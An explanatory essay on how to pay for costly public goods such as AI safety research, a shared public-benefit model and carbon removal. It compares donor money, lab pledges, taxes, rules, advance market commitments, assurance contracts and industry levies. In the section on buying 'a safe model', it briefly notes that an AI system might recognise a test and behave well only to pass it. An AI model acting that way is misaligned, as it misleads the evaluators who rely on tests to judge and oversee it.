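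Preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it. If a factory saves $1 million by polluting a river, and cleaning the river costs $5 million, shareholders who care about the river would rather forgo the $1 million than receive it and pay for the cleanup. Friedman's advice works only when shareholders can do as much good with their dividends as the company could have done directly. This is often not the case for AI labs, because shareholders can't make a lab's model safer by spending their dividends.

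Voting also avoids some of the free riding described earlier. A company might be able to prevent $30 million of harm to strangers by giving up $10 million of profit. A shareholder acting alone would have to spend $10 million to prevent that harm. If shareholders vote to prevent it, they share the loss, and someone who owns a millionth of the company loses only $10. So a person who cares only slightly about strangers might well vote yes.

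In practice, most people own shares through funds, and the fund managers vote for them. Some managers now ask their clients what they want, but pension trustees have little legal room to put ethics ahead of returns. Shareholders with more shares also get more votes, so the ethics of the richest count most, and those who are outvoted have to pay for causes they may dislike. If investors respond more to the feeling of doing good than to how much good they do, they may also vote for symbolic measures that cost little. At Anthropic, the founders could outvote the other shareholders anyway.

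The larger limit is that shareholders can only give up profit that exists. They can vote to make a profitable lab spend more on safety, at least until its rivals overtake it, but a project with nothing to sell has no profit for shareholders to give up.

### What a leading model costs

The most expensive single AI training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times as much as in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, according to Poleg's chart of figures from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. These costs include only the hardware and energy for the run.

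AI developers spend most of their research computing budget on work that comes before the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with less than 10% going to the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. Final runs made up 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. At those proportions, a developer whose final run costs $500 million would spend between $2.2 billion and $5.2 billion on research computing, not counting staff.

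Serving customers costs even more. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. About $448 billion of its commitments fall due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a non-profit that wanted its own data centre would need about $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site and $0.9 billion a year to operate it.

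A non-profit could avoid some of these costs by publishing the model's weights, since users would then pay for their own computing. It could also stay behind the leaders and copy what works. MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai $216 million, and both have released many models. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so last year's abilities soon become cheap to use.

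A model that lags the leaders can still be very useful to schools, hospitals and researchers. It is less useful for preventing a disaster caused by the most advanced systems, because a leading lab won't replace its own model with a weaker one. The $10 billion in the earlier example is more than it takes to build a lagging model, but it might pay for only a year or two of keeping up with the leaders.

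### What donors give

The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion in 2023 to efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The range is wide because nobody keeps good records of what individuals give. Even the upper figure was less than 2% of the world's charitable giving, and well under half of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year.

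AI safety gets much less, roughly a little over $100 million in 2024, based on the main funders' grants. This figure covers research and training meant to stop advanced AI from doing serious harm, and excludes the labs' own spending. More than half came from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, including global health and animal welfare. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was larger than that total.

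| What the money paid for | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI safety research, from donors, 2024 | A little over $100 million |
| Cutting emissions, from donors, 2023 | $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | About $5 billion |
| Anthropic's computing, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | About $40 billion a year |

### What non-profits have built

The best-funded non-profit developer of open models is probably Ai2, a Seattle research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. In August 2025 it won $152 million over five years to build open models for scientists, $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about a day and a half. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to help, since researchers who learn on its chips may later buy them.

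Ai2 gets a lot for its money. It publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the weights, so outsiders can trace how a model came to behave as it does. Its researchers estimate that training the largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, cost about $2.75 million. The model was good for its size but far behind the leading commercial systems, a gap that doesn't matter much for many studies of how models learn.

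LawZero has a more ambitious aim and less money. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic. LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could check whether another system's planned actions are dangerous. The $30 million would cover about seven hours of Anthropic's computing. It can pay for a good research team and tests on small models, but LawZero would need money from governments or much richer donors to build a large one.

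In October 2025, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network jointly committed $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. It funds work on how AI affects jobs, education, culture and democracy. It is not meant to pay for a large model, and $100 million a year would not be enough to do so.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a stake of that size would be worth about $220 billion, although later share sales will have reduced the percentage. Either figure makes the foundation one of the richest charities ever.

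The OpenAI Foundation has spent only a tiny part of its stake in OpenAI. It initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning defences against the harm AI could do, but set no deadline. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community non-profits in the United States in its first large round of grants. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year; $1 billion is less than half a percent of the stake. OpenAI is still private, so the Foundation can't sell shares on the stock market to fund grants.

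### What Anthropic's people have promised

Anthropic's pledges are similar in size, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines how firm they are. The amounts in this table use the closing price of $87.64 a share on 23 November 2026.

| Source of the money | Value | How firm is it? | When could charities get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable yet |
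| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $70 billion | Firm once an employee has completed the gift | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | About $118 billion | Not legally binding | After a lockup of up to a year |

The fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

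About half of Anthropic's employees have joined its donation programme. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction. Donors can't take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for passing it on to a working charity.

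The founders' promise is the largest of the pledges and the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at the private share price in October. A few weeks later it was worth $112 billion at the flotation price, without anyone promising more. The value of all the pledges can fall just as quickly.

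Much less has reached charities so far. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a shelter and two other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to research on AI and jobs, and $150 million to a scheme that places young workers in non-profits. Its $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is political spending rather than charity.

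Pollard quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks the sense of danger around AI will make these donors move faster than earlier ones, but also finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, says spending so much money well is hard. A field that received about $100 million one year can't sensibly absorb $10 billion the next, because there aren't enough trained researchers to hire. Computing is one of the few things a safety project could quickly spend that much on.

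Donors may also choose other causes. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are asking Anthropic's employees for donations too, and they have a good case. But even if only 2% of the pledges went to AI safety each year, the field would receive about $5 billion a year, roughly 50 times what donors gave it in 2024.

### Can AI shareholders fund work that lowers the value of their shares?

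For the first time, private donors may have enough money to pay for a $10 billion public-benefit model. But nearly all of their wealth is in companies that such a model would compete with. If a free model took enough of Anthropic's customers to lower its share price by 5%, the pledges in the table would lose about $13 billion in value, more than the model cost.

Owning shares in a company can influence even unselfish donors' views on regulating it. Consider a founder with $20 billion of shares who plans to give away 80%. A safety law that cut the share price by 10% would cost the founder $400 million and the charities $1.6 billion. The founder could sincerely oppose the law for the charities' sake, but would be right to do so only if the charities could do more good with $1.6 billion than the law would. Someone who has spent years building the company is badly placed to judge that.

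Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would remove most of the conflict. The founders can't sell for up to a year, though some of their shares may be released after about six months. After that, a slow sale would still leave them exposed for a long time. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, but the non-profit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

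AI money sometimes pays for things that could hurt AI companies. Public First Action supports rules that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, although Anthropic may expect to cope with the rules better than its competitors would. The founders could answer doubts about their own pledge by irrevocably giving shares to trustees who have no ties to the company and are free to sell.

Oil offers an encouraging precedent, though the change took a long time. The Rockefeller Family Fund, whose wealth came from Standard Oil, helped pay for journalists to investigate what Exxon, one of that company's successors, had known about climate change. In 2016 the fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, 105 years after the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil.

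## Which arrangements could pay for public goods that cost billions?

A few donors may soon have enough money from AI to pay for a $10 billion model, but everyone else who would benefit can still do so without contributing. Other arrangements address this free riding directly, and the table groups them by how they do so.

| Arrangement | How it deals with free riding | Who pays | What triggers payment |
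|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and carbon prices | Nobody can opt out | Taxpayers or polluters | A law |
| Safety rules | Every competitor bears the same cost | Companies and their customers | Selling the product |
| Public provision | The government spends tax money for everyone | Taxpayers | A budget vote |
| Advance market commitment | The developer gets a paying customer | Governments, donors or companies | Delivery of a product that works |
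| Assurance contract | A pledge counts only if enough others pledge | Willing backers | Reaching the target |
| Industry levy | Competitors contribute by a formula | Companies and their customers | Sales or spending |

### Making everyone pay

If a government taxed each of the 1,000 institutions in the earlier example $10 million to pay for the model, none could benefit from the model without paying. In practice, some institutions would value the model at less than $10 million and end up worse off. The government wouldn't know how many because, like any other funder, it would struggle to find out what people really want.

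A carbon price charges emitters for each tonne of greenhouse gas, through either a tax or permits they have to buy. It can help the climate even if the government spends none of the revenue on climate projects, because it changes what private projects earn. The low-carbon cement described earlier, for example, needs a price of $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide to make up for its extra cost of $40 per tonne of cement.

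Most carbon prices are far below that. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of the world's emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. That average would close only $10.50 of the $40 gap. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* puts the average in Europe and Central Asia at $68, which would close $34 of the gap.

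Governments raised more than $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. That is roughly $6.50 per covered tonne, much less than the average price, assuming the world emits about 57 billion tonnes a year. Governments give factories many permits for free. This reduces revenue but doesn't have to weaken the incentive to cut emissions, since a factory that emits less can often sell the permits it no longer needs.

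Carbon prices also cover emissions unevenly. S&P Global reported in 2025 that they applied to around half of emissions from power and industry but none from farming. Politicians can repeal these prices, too. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell 20% that year, to $27 billion.

Countries can also free ride on each other, because a country that prices carbon bears the cost while the whole world benefits. Its factories may also lose sales to foreign rivals that pay no carbon price. The European Union now applies a carbon charge to imports such as cement and steel to remove that disadvantage. The charge protects European producers at home but doesn't help them when they sell abroad. It also gives exporting countries a reason to introduce their own carbon price, since they would then keep the revenue.

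### Rules that make safety a condition of sale

A safety rule can get companies to pay for a public good without anyone having to collect the money. When the United States tightened exhaust limits for 1975 cars, manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new models and passed much of the cost on to buyers. Few drivers would have chosen to pay extra to clean the air for strangers, but the limits applied to every manufacturer, so none could win customers by selling a cheaper, dirtier car.

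The same approach could work for AI. Suppose thorough safety testing would cost each of five labs $1 billion a year. A lab that did it alone would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits, while its competitors would not. If the law required all five to do it, they would all have the extra cost, customers would probably pay most of it, and $5 billion a year would go to safety without a fundraising campaign.

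The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a condition of sale has little effect on a system that a lab uses only to speed up its own research.

Rules also don't produce a shared model. Unless the law made them publish, the five labs might each spend their $1 billion on similar tests and keep the results secret. Regulators can also demand only what somebody knows how to do. If no one knows how to make a very advanced system reliably obey its operators, a law requiring it will either stop companies from selling such systems or, more likely, lead them to show that they passed an easier test. The research needed to find a method has to be funded in some other way.

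### Public models and public computers

Governments can also build the model themselves. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, one of the few large language models that public institutions have built from start to finish. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights. The developers published the weights, the code and details of the training data, which covered more than 1,000 languages.

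Training the larger Apertus model took up to 4,096 chips on a supercomputer that Switzerland already owned. Renting that many chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $18 million. Apertus did well against other models with openly documented training data, but was far behind the best commercial systems. It is still useful to a hospital that can't send patients' records to an American company, or to a researcher who needs to know what data a model was trained on.

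Larger public programmes mostly provide computing power and leave others to decide what to build with it. The table compares their planned budgets with private spending.

| Public plan | Planned money | Equivalent private spending |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource, as a federal task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | A year's share is about four days of Anthropic's computing |
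| European AI gigafactories, as announced in 2025 | A €20 billion fund for four or five sites | Under two weeks of the five big technology companies' 2026 capital expenditure |
| A "CERN for AI", as the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed it in 2025 | About €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | A year's share is about a third of Anthropic's yearly computing |

The American programme began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing time from government laboratories and companies. It gives academics access to chips they couldn't afford, but divides them among hundreds of projects, so no one gets enough to train a leading model. Europe planned to put around 100,000 advanced chips in each gigafactory, but the plan relies on private partners, who will want paying customers. A gigafactory could therefore rent most of its chips to ordinary businesses, which may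 help the European economy without producing any public good.

The original CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows how countries can share a large bill. Each member's contribution depends on its national income, so members don't have to negotiate from scratch every year over who values physics most. A similar treaty could pay for the $10 billion model, which brings $20 billion of benefit. Countries that together received just over half of the benefit would gain more than they paid, even if no others joined.

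CERN costs only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, though, and its members have little reason to keep the discovery of a new particle secret from each other. An advanced AI model could be worth a great deal to a country's companies and armed forces. Governments might therefore prefer to spend the money at home, or join the shared project and keep their best researchers out of it.

Publicly built models haven't kept pace with those of the leading labs, and their budgets were too small for them to do so. That is a poor reason to give up on public funding for work that doesn't need the largest models, such as independent testing. But a public project meant to influence the most advanced systems would need tens of billions of dollars over several years, and legislators would have to keep approving the money before they knew whether the project would work.

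### Paying only for results

In an advance market commitment, governments and donors make a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it, so they pay only once it works. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

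Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that such a promise addresses what economists call a hold-up problem. If a company spends $500 million on a vaccine factory, buyers can then push the vaccine's price down almost to the cost of running the factory, because the company can't recover its $500 million by walking away. A company that foresees this won't build the factory, but setting the price in advance removes that risk.

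If donors promise only a subsidy on each dose, a company with no competitors can build a small factory and collect the entire fund slowly. The pneumococcal scheme therefore tied the money to capacity. Poor countries needed about 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply 30 million a year for ten years got a claim on 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. In return, it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. GSK and Pfizer each made that commitment in 2010, and the Serum Institute, an Indian manufacturer, qualified with a cheaper vaccine in 2019.

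More than 150 million children received the vaccine over the decade, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Each year of healthy life gained cost only $83 at the initial prices. But the commitment may not have caused these benefits, because manufacturers might have supplied the vaccine anyway. A version for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and versions for poor countries were in late trials. Kremer and colleagues say they have no valid way to know what would otherwise have happened.

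Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international agency bought for poor countries at about the same time without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. The $1.5 billion therefore works out to about $125 per year of healthy life saved, not counting the ordinary price of the extra doses.

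This assessment may be somewhat too favourable. It relies on an old estimate of how much disease the bacterium caused, and the burden was already falling in poor countries. The rotavirus vaccine may also have been slower for unrelated reasons. The three economists had also helped design the scheme. Even so, the vaccine does so much good for its price that the commitment would have been worthwhile with only a small chance of getting it to people sooner.

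Advance market commitments are harder to use for original research. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. A commitment for a vaccine in late trials has to get factories built, while for a vaccine that nobody has invented, the promised payment has to be large enough to persuade investors to risk failure.

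Promising to pay only for success can be expensive. Suppose a public-benefit model costs $10 billion, takes five years and has a 50% chance of working, and investors want a return of 20% a year. They would need a promise of about $50 billion (10 × 1.2^5 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 49.8). Since the sponsors have a 50% chance of paying that in five years, the promise costs them about $20 billion in today's money if they can borrow at 4%. A grant would cost them $10 billion. The extra money protects the sponsors from paying for a failure and makes developers bet on their own ideas, which is useful when the developers know much more than the sponsors about what will work.

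The sponsors can also free ride on each other. An advance market commitment gives the developer a customer, but someone has to agree to be that customer, and each government would rather another government did.

### Carbon removal and its largest customer

Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, copied the vaccine idea in 2022 by promising to spend about $1 billion by 2030. Its founders included the payments company Stripe, Google's parent Alphabet, and Shopify. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that the group has raised its commitment to $1.8 billion, with Anthropic among the buyers.

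Frontier's members have signed contracts worth almost $700 million for 1.8 million tonnes of carbon removal from 53 projects, according to Trellis' *Anthropic joins Google, Stripe and others in $900 million carbon removal initiative*. That is nearly $390 a tonne, about 18 times the average carbon price. The projects delivered only about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, though that was twice as much as in 2024. Frontier expected more than 50,000 in 2026. Buying at today's prices makes sense mainly to learn which methods can become cheap. Frontier thinks some could eventually cost around $100 a tonne.

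Unlike the vaccine fund, which was open to any company that met the specification, Frontier studies applicants and chooses which to buy from. It plans to put its new money into 10 to 15 larger commitments, with contracts that can run to 2040. It also wants to see how government policy could pay for each project's removals by the time Frontier's contract ends. Frontier estimates that large-scale removal would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which no group of companies will provide.

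Microsoft matters much more to this market than Frontier. By spring 2026 it had voluntarily contracted for more than 36.4 million tonnes of carbon removal, compared with Frontier's 1.8 million, according to figures in S&P Global. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) puts Microsoft's share of all disclosed purchases of long-lasting removal at 78.5%.

In April 2026, Microsoft employees began telling some carbon removal developers that purchases were on hold, in one case citing financial considerations, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Three days later, the company's chief sustainability officer said "Our carbon removal program has not ended", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026). Microsoft kept buying, but BloombergNEF estimated that it had bought 8.55 million tonnes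 by mid-July, about 80% less than a year earlier, according to ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%* (2026). Sales across the market fell by 66%.

Other buyers only partly made up for this. The carbon credit rating firm Sylvera reports in its *Carbon Market Data Snapshot Q2 2026* (2026) that companies other than Microsoft agreed to buy 12 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, up 73% from a year earlier. But the energy company Woodside accounted for half of that. More than two-thirds of the 12 million tonnes will come from planting and restoring vegetation, which can burn or be cut down. New orders for filtering carbon dioxide from the air fell by 93%, to 46,000 tonnes.

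The signs are better among smaller customers. Rink calculates that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier account for only 17% of the long-lasting removal under contract but 90% of what has been delivered. Most deliveries in 2025 came from biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste, which needs much less equipment than an air-filtering plant. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) also finds strong growth from a small base. But small orders for cheap methods won't pay for the first large plants, which Microsoft's big contracts were meant to support.

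Microsoft's retreat from buying carbon credits is one of the more direct signs of AI competing with climate technology for money. *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure between April and June 2026. According to Sylvera, the value of newly announced carbon credit deals across all companies fell by $5.2 billion in the first half of the year. That is about an eighth of Microsoft's AI infrastructure spending in one quarter, and buyers would have paid it over many years, so Microsoft could evidently have afforded to continue. The company says it is being disciplined in managing its purchases, and one developer's account of a phone call isn't enough to establish whether AI spending was the cause. Either way, its retreat shows that building a plant for a voluntary buyer is risky.

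### Could anyone buy "a safe model"?

A vaccine buyer can check clinical trials, and a carbon removal buyer can at least try to measure the tonnes removed. Sponsors of a safe AI model would have to specify what they wanted before anyone had built it, in enough detail for a court to decide whether a developer had earned $50 billion.

Testing can't easily settle that. If a model runs *n* times without a serious failure, and the tests are a fair sample of real use, a buyer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million clean runs. That is feasible for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but the failures that matter most might not appear in tests, either because they occur only when a system has more power than anyone would give it in a test, or because the system recognises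 the test and behaves well to pass. With $50 billion at stake, the developer would also have a strong incentive to train its model on anything that resembled the test.

For the vaccine scheme, Kremer and colleagues recommend that countries pay part of the price themselves when a vaccine is still far from being developed, so that sponsors don't waste money on one that meets the specification but nobody wants. Sponsors of AI safety research could similarly pay only if several competing labs adopted a safety method and contributed some of their own money. That would show the method was practical, but not that it would prevent a disaster, because the labs might adopt it just to please regulators.

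Sponsors could also buy smaller things that are easier to check. They could pay for tools that find flaws testers have secretly planted in a model, or for software mathematically proven to meet its specification. Companies would probably lobby for specifications that their own products already met, as Kremer and colleagues warn for vaccines. Separate teams could design rival schemes and compete for the sponsors' money, which would make it harder for one company to shape the only option.

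### Pledges that depend on each other

Some potential backers hold back because they expect a project to fail and waste their money. An assurance contract removes that worry by collecting the money only if pledges reach a target. Kickstarter, the crowdfunding website, works this way. But if everyone still expects the project to fail, nobody has a reason to take the trouble to pledge, so it fails.

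*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) added a bonus to the assurance contract. If the target is missed, the organiser pays a small sum to everyone who pledged.

Suppose 100 hospitals would each gain $12 million from a shared AI model that costs $900 million. An organiser asks each to pledge $10 million and will build the model only if all 100 agree. If any of them refuses, the organiser collects nothing and pays $500,000 to each hospital that did pledge. One hospital's choice looks like this:

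| What the other 99 do | It pledges | It refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 pledge | Gains $2 million ($12 million of benefit minus $10 million) | Gains nothing, because the project fails |
| At least one refuses | Gains the $500,000 bonus | Gains nothing |

Pledging is better for the hospital in both rows, so it doesn't have to guess what the others will do. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. If all the hospitals reason this way, they all pledge, the organiser collects $1 billion and builds the model for $900 million, and nobody receives a bonus. With an ordinary assurance contract, the hospital would gain nothing in the second row whether or not it pledged, and pledging would take a little staff time.

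The result depends on the project needing a pledge from every hospital. If the target were 90 pledges, a hospital that expected 90 others to pledge would do better to refuse, since it would get the $12 million benefit for free. But if all 100 must pledge and each is 99% likely to sign, the project will succeed only about 37% of the time. A single refusal would leave the organiser owing 99 bonuses, or $49.5 million, so the organiser would need a rich sponsor.

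Hospitals also don't all want the model equally, and one that values it at $5 million would refuse to pay $10 million. The organiser can set the pledge just below the lowest value, but the mechanism is much weaker if the organiser doesn't know what that value is. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that when each backer's value could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, the organiser's expected profit, before the cost of building anything, grows only with the square root of the number of backers. The formula in Tabarrok's paper also gives the square root, although the paper states that profit grows in direct proportion to the number of backers.

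For values between zero and $20 million, the result is:

| Backers | Average total benefit | Organiser's average takings after bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 billion | About $40 million |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | About $400 million |

The organiser collects 4% of the benefit when there are 100 backers and 0.4% when there are 10,000. Backers pledge partly because their own pledge might be the one that reaches the target, which is very unlikely in a large crowd.

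Laboratory tests have still been encouraging. In *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), a Marginal Revolution blog post, Tabarrok reports that bonuses raised the success rate of campaigns from 30% to 67% in one set of experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. But *Two Novel Mechanisms for Funding and Discovering Public Goods* describes groups of only ten people and campaigns that lasted two minutes.

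In a newer experiment, people had to decide whether to sell their property to a project that needed several owners to agree. By the second half of the sessions, projects succeeded nearly twice as often with the bonus, according to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* reports a small field trial that asked people to help pay farmers for practices that benefit the environment. Both studies involved far less money than a billion-dollar contract would.

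Samuelson concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could provide the right amount of a public good. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that conclusion. The challenge is strongest when there are few backers and their interests are well known. It does not solve Samuelson's harder problem of finding out what millions of people really want.

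The contract suits a handful of governments or AI labs much better than a crowd. If each of five labs were 95% likely to sign an agreement that needed all of them, it would take effect about 77% of the time. Treaties often use a similar condition. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries had joined, together producing at least 55% of the world's emissions.

### A shared fund for AI companies

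AI companies could pay for safety research together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. With several donors, they created a safety research fund of just over $10 million, an amount Anthropic now spends on computing in a little over two hours.

A small levy could raise far more, depending on what it applied to. A 1% levy on the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $100 billion a year as of mid-2026, would raise about $1 billion a year. The same levy on the capital expenditure of the five largest technology companies would raise $7 billion a year, enough to pay for the $10 billion model in less than a year and a half. These companies could easily afford it, but most of them already have their own AI models and might object to funding a free competitor.

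A voluntary fund is vulnerable to free-riding. Suppose five labs each pay in $200 million, and each dollar of research brings each lab 30 cents of benefit through fewer accidents and better products. Together they gain $1.5 billion for $1 billion. But a lab that leaves saves $200 million and loses only $60 million of benefit, so it is $140 million better off. If the others reason the same way, the fund collapses. The members could share the results only with each other, but then a careless lab outside the group wouldn't learn how to be safer, and teaching such labs is much of the fund's purpose.

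American electricity companies set up the Electric Power Research Institute in the early 1970s, when Congress was considering a tax to pay for a public research agency. For years the institute ran one of the largest private research programmes in the country, but its income fell in the 1990s, as utilities prepared to compete with each other and had less interest in sharing research. American cattle farmers can't withdraw their support in this way, because federal law makes all of them pay $1 for each animal they sell. The money funds research and advertising for beef.

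A legal levy would also reduce the antitrust risk, because companies that pay it are obeying the law, not making an agreement with each other. An agreement among rivals to delay new models or add the same safety surcharge to their prices could look like a cartel. Joint research is much less risky, because competition law is fairly tolerant of it. An American law from 1984 requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and limits the damages companies face if they tell the authorities about the project within 90 days of signing the agreement.

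Regulators have good reason to watch even joint projects with a public purpose. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although each knew how to do it. AI labs that met to set a common safety standard might likewise choose the one that cost them least. An independent body could instead collect the levy and choose the research, with the labs giving technical advice but having no vote.
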